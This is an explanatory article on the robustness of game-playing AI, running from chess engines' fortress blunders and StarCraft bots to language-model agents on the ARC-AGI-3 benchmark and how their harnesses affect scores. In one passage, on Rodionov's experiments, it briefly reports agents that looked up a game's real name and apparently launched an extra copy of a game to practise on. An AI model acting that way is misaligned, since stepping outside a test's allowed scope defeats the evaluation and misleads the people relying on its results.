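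An opponent who knows about the effect can provoke it. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of Friedel's 1983 article, describes how he did this against a popular chess computer of the time. He could have captured a knight in the corner, but the machine would then have won with its two pawns. He moved his king away instead, a move he calls "nonsensical" and which would have been so against a person. The machine gave up both pawns, one after the other, to delay losing the knight, and the game was a draw.

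Programmers reduced the problem by extending the search. One early remedy was to follow the best line for another two half-moves to check whether the threat had really gone, but Berliner pointed out that this catches only threats that take one move. He concluded in 1973 that programs of the standard design could never reach master level. This proved too pessimistic, because computers became fast enough to search much further ahead. According to the survey *Computer Chess and Search*, Cray Blitz originally discarded unpromising moves to save time but stopped doing so once it had a faster machine. In 2020, Friedel could not get a modern engine to repeat one of the old mistakes, even when he allowed it only a thousandth of a second per move.

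### Fortresses

Searching deeper helps only if the formula's mistake eventually leads to something concrete, such as a lost piece. In a fortress, one side is behind in material but the other cannot break through. The formula still counts the extra material, and searching another ten moves only finds more positions with the same extra material.

Berliner's thesis describes a simple position in which White is a pawn ahead and can win by walking the king around the edge of the board. If each side had one more pawn on a certain file, White would still be a pawn ahead, but the position would be a draw because the king's route would be closed, as a human player can see. The programs of 1974 would have failed to win even the original position, because they moved the king to the square with the highest score and then, finding no better move, moved it off again.

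A program in a fortress normally just wastes time, but it can lose because of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Suppose a program's formula scores a blocked position at +0.8, and +0.3 after it gives away a pawn to open the position. The program shuffles its pieces until its search reaches the draw. Shuffling then scores 0 and giving up the pawn scores +0.3, so it gives up the pawn. If the open position is actually bad for it, the program has turned a draw into a likely loss even though it applied the rule correctly.

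Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, used this against Rybka, then the leading chess program, in a 2008 game on the Internet Chess Club. Copeland writes in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* that Nakamura let Rybka take space until the pawns were completely locked, then gave up each of his rooks for a less valuable piece. With the fifty-move draw approaching, Rybka opened the position with a pawn move. Copeland considers this a serious mistake, though Rybka could still have drawn. Rybka later missed a chance to build a fortress of its own and was checkmated after 271 moves, even though Nakamura had turned most of his remaining pawns into bishops instead of queens.

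Each side had three minutes for the whole game, or about two-thirds of a second per move, so the short time limit may explain part of the loss. But Rybka had already made the same kind of mistake in a much slower game, the fourth of a ten-game match against another program, Zappa, in Mexico City in September 2007. Chess Programming Wiki's *Zappa versus Rybka 2007* lists all of that game's moves.

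After Rybka's 60th move, a pawn advance, it had a queen and five pawns against Zappa's two rooks, bishop and one pawn. Neither side then captured anything or moved a pawn until move 109, when Rybka pushed a pawn to a square where Zappa could take it without losing anything in return, and Zappa did. Rybka could have delayed the push by only one move before the game became a draw under the fifty-move rule. By move 122 Rybka had lost two more pawns in exchange for one, and Zappa checkmated it on move 180.

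Doggers, who was standing beside the board, reports in *What a way to win* that Rybka's operator offered a draw at around move 100 and that Zappa's operator declined, although Zappa had no winning chances. Zappa's operator knew that Rybka's score for the position was above zero and that Rybka would give up a pawn to avoid the draw. Doggers attributes the positive score to Rybka's extra material. But both sides had 14 points on the traditional scale, so Rybka must have used different piece values or counted something else, perhaps the three pawns that no enemy pawn could stop. Zappa won the match 5½–4½, and a draw in this game would have made it 5–5.

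The person using the trick had to understand the program but didn't have to be a stronger player. The trick worked more than once, though usually only for a draw. The chess blogger Dana Mackenzie passes on a reader's account of Nakamura giving up material to block positions in very fast games, then drawing under the fifty-move rule while a piece or two behind. It didn't work in a later match against Stockfish, when Nakamura had Rybka's help and again closed the position. Chess.com's *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* reports that he opened it himself on move 115, based on Rybka's analysis, and lost.

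Programmers can handle a known fortress by lowering the engine's score as the fifty-move limit approaches, or by reducing the value of rooks when the pawns are locked. Both are patches for particular cases, like KataGo's extra training on rings. Friedel wrote in 2020 that some positions people find fairly simple were still extremely difficult for engines.

### Why this did not work for StarCraft

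Programs of this kind never played full games of StarCraft well, for reasons that have little to do with the evaluation.

The number of possible actions is one obstacle. A chess player usually has about 30 or 40 legal moves. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that AlphaStar, which can combine many units, orders and locations, has about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Looking two steps ahead would produce about 10^52 sequences, even without counting the opponent's actions. Alpha-beta pruning would cut this to around 10^26 at best. A program can group the actions into a few plans, such as "attack" or "expand", but then it can't find any action that the plans leave out.

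StarCraft also hides most of what the opponent is doing. A search needs a starting position, so the program has to guess the hidden parts. It could search from several guesses and average the results, but this causes a subtler error. Suppose the enemy army is either to the north or to the south. In each imagined game, the program can see where the army is and sends its defenders the right way, so the base always survives. The average therefore suggests that the base is safe, although in the real game the program won't have the information it needs to place the defenders. Sending a scout also appears to gain nothing, because the army's location is already visible in each imagined game.

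Finally, the program needs a model that predicts the result of each action many times faster than the game runs. The rules of chess fit into a short program, but StarCraft's depend on how units accelerate, collide and block each other. The commercial game also doesn't let a program copy a position and play thousands of continuations from it. David Churchill's UAlbertaBot, a program for the original StarCraft, used search only where a rough model was enough. It searched for a good order for its buildings, and it simulated battles to decide whether to attack or retreat. The battle simulator left out collisions between units, which matter a great deal in a narrow passage. In microRTS, which has simple rules and a built-in simulator, programs that search can play whole games, but they have not beaten the best scripted or trained programs.

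Most StarCraft bots therefore relied on scripts for their overall plans. A script responds only to situations its author thought of. For example, a bot might send all its soldiers after any enemy that enters its base. This is sensible against an attack, but an opponent can send one fast unit to run in circles and keep the whole army busy.

Early attacks exposed the same weakness when programs played each other. ZZZKBot, a Zerg bot known for attacking within the first few minutes, won the annual AIIDE StarCraft competition in 2017 against many bots with far more elaborate plans. People regard such a rush as a gamble because it ruins the attacker's economy if the defender holds, but it is much less risky against a script that spends the opening preparing for a long game. Later that year, the professional player Song Byung-gu beat four bots, including ZZZKBot, at Sejong University in Seoul.

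### Robust at what level of play

A search program's performance may drop less than a learned program's only because it was weaker to begin with, so a smaller drop doesn't by itself show that search is robust and learning is brittle. CadiaPlayer could play dozens of new games, but its designers never claimed that it could compete with a specialist program at chess or Go. A scripted StarCraft bot may play equally well on a new map and still lose to an AlphaStar that has lost a third of its strength.

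The smallest of Ruoss and colleagues' searchless chess agents lost about 500 rating points in Fischer random. For a fair comparison, researchers could restrict Stockfish's search until it had the same rating as the agent in ordinary chess, then enter both in Fischer random against the same opponents. The restriction is needed because a full-strength Stockfish could play much worse than usual and still win nearly every game. If the restricted engine also lost 500 points, the new starting positions or the rating scale would explain most of the drop. If it lost 100, the trained agent's predictions would be the more likely cause. I would expect the engine to lose less because it would still calculate every exchange from the rules, although a shallow search depends heavily on the engine's formula for scoring positions.

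Among top programs, Rybka and KataGo make the closest comparison. Both were about the best at their games, both searched from exact rules, and both lost to people who steered them into a kind of position they overrated. KataGo's failure was worse because it often lost outright, while Rybka's opponents usually got only a draw. Part of that difference comes from the games, since a blocked chess position is drawn and Go has no equivalent. In both programs, search protected against any danger it could reach in time but did little about an error in judging positions that appeared in nearly every position it examined.

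The two designs have become more similar. Since 2020, Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions inside an alpha-beta search. It still works out captures and checkmates from the rules, but its network learned to judge quiet positions from training examples, so it can also misjudge positions that are rare in those examples.

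## How people and newer agents adapt to an unfamiliar game

A search program must be given the rules of a game, and a trained policy needs practice at it. People often start a new video game with neither and work out how to play by pressing a few buttons. In 2026, agents built on language models learned to do the same in turn-based puzzle games, often in fewer moves than people.

### What people bring to a new game

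In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much of this speed comes from what people already know. They built a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids dangerous objects, then redrew it to hide familiar cues without changing the rules. Hiding some of these cues raised the time people needed from about two minutes to more than 20. The most important knowledge was very general, such as how to tell objects from the background and the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. A learning agent took about as long on a redrawn version as on the original because it started with no such knowledge.

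People are therefore brittle too, in that their performance can fall when only the pictures change. But even their slow time of 20 minutes is very short compared with the time agents need to learn from scratch.

A new player first has to find out which on-screen object the buttons control. *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (Jaiswal and Srivastava, 2024) describes a program that does this with a procedure based on research with infants. The program looks for an object with a unique appearance, then for one that never leaves the screen. If several candidates remain, it presses keys and checks which object responds consistently. It sorts everything else into a few categories, such as stationary objects and harmful moving ones, and learns how to react to each.

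In Space Invaders, this program got the maximum score on the original game and kept it when the researchers changed the objects' colours, sizes or pictures. When they moved the enemies, its score fell to 42% of the maximum. A DQN agent scored 51% on the original and between 28% and 31% on the variants, hardly better than the 27% for random play. The program had an advantage because it received a list of objects, while DQN had to learn from the screen. The program's lower score after the researchers moved the enemies shows that knowing about objects protects against some changes more than others.

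*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) reports that people learned to play several Atari games well within minutes, while the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours of play. People also coped with altered games much better than agents did in the HackAtari study, and they easily outscored the algorithms in the Sonic contest.

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis and colleagues built an agent called EMPA to learn in the same way. EMPA considers many possible rules for what happens when two kinds of object touch. It touches objects it knows little about to test them, drops the rules that don't fit what happens, and plans by simulating the game with the rest. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned roughly as quickly as people.

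Unlike people, EMPA received the objects directly instead of a picture, and it described the rules in much the same terms as the language the games were written in. Jaiswal and Srivastava point out that relying on such a detailed model of the environment has significant practical limits. EMPA shows that good assumptions and deliberate testing are enough for fast learning, but its designers had to supply the assumptions.

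### Expert skill in unfamiliar positions

Knowledge that helps in familiar situations can be useless in others, even for an expert. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon let players look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. With randomly placed pieces, the master did no better than the beginner. The master had been remembering familiar groups of pieces, and random positions contain few of these.

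The study had only one master and one beginner, and it tested memory, not the choice of moves. Later research found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards. Still, the result suggests that human expertise also depends partly on the kinds of positions a player has trained on. A master facing a strange position recognises less and so has to calculate more, much like a program whose value estimate has become unreliable.

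People can also notice that something is wrong and change their approach during the game, as MaNa did when he found that harassment worked against AlphaStar. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had no comparable way to learn during a match, because their networks stopped changing when training ended.

### A test without rules or goals

A fair test of adaptation needs games that are new to every player. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched such a test, ARC-AGI-3, on 25 March 2026 (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the colours mean, what the keys do or how to win.

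The designers of ARC-AGI-3 left out cues that depend on culture: numbers, letters and recognisable pictures, such as keys or flowers. They kept objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. These are the general cues that mattered most in Dubey and colleagues' experiment. According to their technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers also checked that random play would solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

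The benchmark has 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models and half are for an annual competition. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so preparing for the public games should help less.

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person takes on first seeing the game. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the agent's count, the score for the level is

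S = (h / a)²

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Thinking is free, and only actions that affect the game count.

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level. An agent that finishes the whole game but always takes 20 actions scores 25%. If another agent matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck, it scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. The second agent scores higher even though only the first one finished the game, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that an agent solves 40% of the games.

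The human baseline is also higher than it may seem. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed that level, which excludes those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. People as a group can solve every game, but most individuals would fail some of them.

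### Nine months of scores

The table shows the scores that ARC Prize verified in 2026. The standard harness and the provider adapter are two versions of the software that connects a language model to the game.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | |
| End of June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
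| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The March and July figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and the June figure comes from Seth Karten's *Continual Harness*. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results the foundation released on 4 December.

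In March, the technical report said that current AI systems scored below 1% on games that people can solve. By September, an agent was playing unfamiliar games more efficiently than most of the people who had tried them. It is therefore no longer correct to say in general that AI can't adapt to a new game, at least for games of this kind.

It is less clear how unfamiliar the games were to the later models. Developers can generate thousands of similar games and train on them, which would make the private games more familiar to a model even if none leaked. The technical report argues that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. For example, Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning although nobody had given it that numbering. ARC Prize tried to prevent this in the new benchmark by making the private games different from the public ones.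 The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from practice on similar games and how much from a more general ability.

The annual competition tests smaller systems, which play hidden games on limited hardware without internet access. Tufa Labs won in 2026 with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. The same group had won a 30-day preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%. Its 2025 agent used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried those to look for a winning combination.

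### What the harness changes

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it becomes too long.

OpenAI investigated the difference after GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July. In the official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after each action, and it also lost the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. It had to interpret the game again each turn from brief notes and a partial record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

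Other teams went further with the same model on the same 25 public games.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and history condensed | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA-labs OO Agents | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.35% |
| Rodionov's, with written notes | 95.97% |
| Rodionov's, with a program checked against past moves | 98.97% |

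*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes the third harness. Zeng and colleagues developed Schema. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) describes the last two. NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar jump for another model, Claude Opus 5, from a baseline of 30% to 100% on the public games.

These scores come from the teams themselves, and the public games are the easier set. Schema's score also benefits from replays. Zeng and colleagues first ran the model at one level of reasoning effort, then replayed every game that scored below 80 at a higher level and kept the better result. Human testers got only one attempt at each game. But these details could not explain most of the difference between 13% and 96%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the 13% score must have greatly understated what it could do.

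ARC Prize has good reason to distrust special harnesses, because a designer who knows the games can write useful strategies into the software, and the score then partly measures the designer's intelligence. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness using three of the public games, and ARC Prize tried it on others. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

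This objection applies much less to keeping a model's reasoning, which contains no information about any game. Keeping the reasoning also makes the comparison with people fairer, since the human testers could remember their thoughts between moves. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, but the adapter is a better test of whether an agent can work out a new game.

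The September results support this view. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium to maximum. More thinking apparently helped most when the model had to reconstruct its understanding from notes. It also cut the cost of the standard test from about $48,000 at medium effort to $26,000 at maximum, because the model needed fewer turns.

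Researchers disagree about what else holds agents back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes a competition entry, concludes that perception limits performance on ARC-AGI-3 more than planning does. ARC Prize's technical report rules out perception as the limiting factor, based on the 97.1% score with the Duke harness. That score is weak evidence, because the harness let the model analyse the grids with Python code, which may have helped it perceive them. The competition entry had to run on a single graphics card, so the largest models may not have the same limits.

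### Working out the rules during play

Many of the successful agents build a world model, an internal account of how the game changes after each action. EMPA built its world model from rules in a fixed language, whereas a language model can write the rules in ordinary code or notes. Schema has the language model write a program, and its method has five main steps.

1. Observe. The agent receives only a grid of numbers, so it has to decide which cells form an object and which properties matter. Zeng and colleagues call this state grounding.
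2. Write down the rules. The agent proposes how each action changes the objects and puts this into a program.
3. Test the predictions. It runs the program on earlier moves and compares the predicted grids with the real ones.
4. Plan. It looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal inside the program, which costs no actions in the game.
5. Revise. It carries out the plan, and if the game does something unexpected, it corrects the program and plans again.

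Suppose a blue square moves one step right each time the agent presses a key, and stops at a grey cell. The agent might write the rule "move right unless the next cell is grey". When the square later reaches an orange cell, it jumps to the other side of the grid. The rule predicted an ordinary step, so the agent knows it is wrong about orange cells. It could add "orange cells move the square to another orange cell" and try a second orange cell to check. The agent has to guess the goal in the same way, for instance by noting what changed just before a level ended.

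A trained policy does not compare what it expected with what happened, so the Pong agent that followed the opponent's paddle kept doing so when the paddle stopped. An agent that writes down its predictions can check them against the result and discover that a rule is false after a single move.

Other systems use variations of this method. In the NVIDIA-labs harness, the agent submits a prediction with each batch of actions, so every batch is also an experiment. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts for later use. Recording rejected hypotheses stops the agent from repeating a failed experiment after it has lost track of the earlier conversation. The entry scored 75.56% on the leaderboard visible during the competition, using an open model on one graphics card.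 According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for rules and positions.

The method still depends on the model making good guesses about the rules. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that three kinds of error, which Rodionov summarises, explain these scores. Sometimes a model noticed what an action did in one place but didn't generalise it into a rule. Sometimes it mistook the game for a familiar one with different rules. Sometimes it finished an early level without learning the rule that later levels required. The second error resembles the failures of the trained agents, since the model was applying habits from games it knew.

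### Whether the program matters

Rodionov tested which parts of the method help by comparing four versions of his agent. The first kept only written notes about the rules, and the second also had to maintain a program. The third had to simplify its program regularly. The fourth did all this and checked that the program reproduced every recorded observation exactly. All four could run code at any time.

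He ran each version on the 25 public games with two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34% with the weaker model at lower effort to 73% with the stronger model at higher effort. With the same model and effort, the best and worst versions differed by only 5 to 14 points. The checking version always scored highest, but its price-weighted token use was roughly two to three times that of written notes alone. With GPT-5.5, the version that only had to write a program did worse than the one with notes.

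GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort needed only written notes to finish every public level, and it took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong model therefore doesn't need a formal program for games of this size. Rodionov cautions that the model came out after the public games, so its training data may have included material about them. In his earlier experiments, one agent found out a game's real name and another apparently started a second copy of a game to practise on, so he isolated the later agents more carefully.

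A high average score doesn't guarantee that an agent will take a sensible approach every time. In one game, the checking version scored 4.76% with the stronger model at higher effort, but between 48% and 100% under the other three conditions. In a run that Rodionov discarded for technical reasons, an agent spent 1,008 actions on a level with a baseline of 61. People can also become fixed on a wrong idea.

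### Joining learned rules to classical search

An agent that has a game's rules as a program can use the search methods of older game programs. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to two-player games. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a description of the rules in ordinary language and the records of five games. It then writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out the result of each move and recognises the end of the game.

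The system then turns every recorded move into a test. If the program predicts the wrong position or rejects a legal move, the language model is given the error to try to fix. Once the program passes all the tests or the budget runs out, Monte Carlo tree search uses it to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations per move. Here the language model writes the rules as a program, whereas in general game playing the organisers had to write them as exact logical statements.

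Lehrach and colleagues tested the system on ten games, including four they had invented so that no model could have read about them. In the five games without hidden information, it played about as well as a search that used the real rules, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. It did at least as well as Gemini in nine of the ten games. Gemini was therefore more useful for writing the rules than for choosing moves directly.

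The system's main failure in writing rules was gin rummy. After 500 attempts, the program still correctly predicted fewer than 80% of the changes in new games, probably because the scoring has so many stages. The system beat Gemini at gin rummy anyway, but Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's weak play.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows that a program can pass its tests by predicting random games accurately and still be inadequate for real play. Suppose a special capture becomes possible on one move in 10,000 when both sides play at random, and the tests are five recorded games with 250 moves in total. There is only about a 2.5% chance that the capture appears in them, so a program that leaves it out will almost certainly pass. A strong opponent might use the capture in every game, and a search that relies on the program would fail to anticipate it.

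This is the same training distribution problem that affects the policy, but in the world model. A written description of the rules helps because it can include the capture even if no recorded game does. An agent that learns only by playing has no such description, so it needs to look for rare situations on purpose.

### Real time, hidden information and adaptive opponents

Unlike StarCraft II and Dota 2, the games in ARC-AGI-3 wait for the player to act, because the designers wanted to test reasoning and not reflexes. Rodionov's agents took a median of about four and a half hours per game, while people who solved a game in ARC Prize's tests took a median of eight minutes, though the two sets of games were not identical. An agent that needs minutes to revise its rules could lose a StarCraft II match in that time.

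SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, plays in real time by watching the screen and controlling a virtual keyboard and mouse. It combines a Gemini model with training on video games. It completed more tasks than its predecessor in games that DeepMind had kept out of the training, including ASKA, a Viking survival game, and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. However, these tasks involved following instructions, such as collecting a resource, rather than beating an opponent. Gemini had also presumably been trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, so only playing the game was new to SIMA 2. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 still struggled with long, multi-step tasks and had a short memory. The memory is short partly because the agent has to respond quickly.

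Language-model agents have also played StarCraft II, with a lot of help. In *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023), Ma, Mi and colleagues translated the game into text and let the model choose general actions, such as training a unit or expanding, while scripts carried them out. Their agent could beat the game's built-in program at a medium-high difficulty setting. *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) added expert tactical advice to the model's instructions and beat the highest standard setting for the first time. That result is weak evidence of adaptation, because the advice came from people who already knew the game. The agent also played far below AlphaStar's level.

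There is more evidence about hidden information. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't entirely exclude hidden states or other characters, since ARC Prize invited designers to include them in its games. OpenAI also cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The player can't see the order of upcoming cards, although the game waits for each decision.

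When an opponent's cards are hidden, a world model has to represent what the player can't see. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) requires its programs to include a function that generates a complete history consistent with what the player has observed. Lehrach and colleagues used the same idea with a version of Monte Carlo tree search that groups all the positions a player can't tell apart. This prevents the search from choosing moves based on information the player doesn't have, such as the location of an enemy army.

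Guessing the hidden information was harder than learning the rules. Lehrach and colleagues also tried a stricter setting in which the recorded games never revealed it. In Bargaining, a negotiation game, the program's reconstructions passed every test on the recorded games but only 67% of the tests on new ones. The system still matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five games with hidden information, which suggests that a rough guess is enough against a weak opponent, though wrong guesses would do more harm against a strong one.

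Adaptive opponents could be the hardest test for agents of this type. The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game don't change in response to what the player has learned, so every confirmed rule stays useful. But a human opponent can change plans when the old one stops working. If an opponent attacks early in three games, an agent may record "this player attacks early" and prepare a defence that ruins its own economy. The opponent can then prepare for a long game, and an agent that still follows its rule ends up in a losing position. It would have to treat such a rule as a guess, because the opponent is also watching the agent and can adapt.

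The experiments with KataGo show how to look for this weakness. Researchers could have people or a trained adversary play one of the new agents hundreds of times at a game the agent chooses, and let the agent update its notes between matches. If the attackers' win rate rose at first and then fell, the agent would have learned to defend itself, which KataGo needed further training to do.
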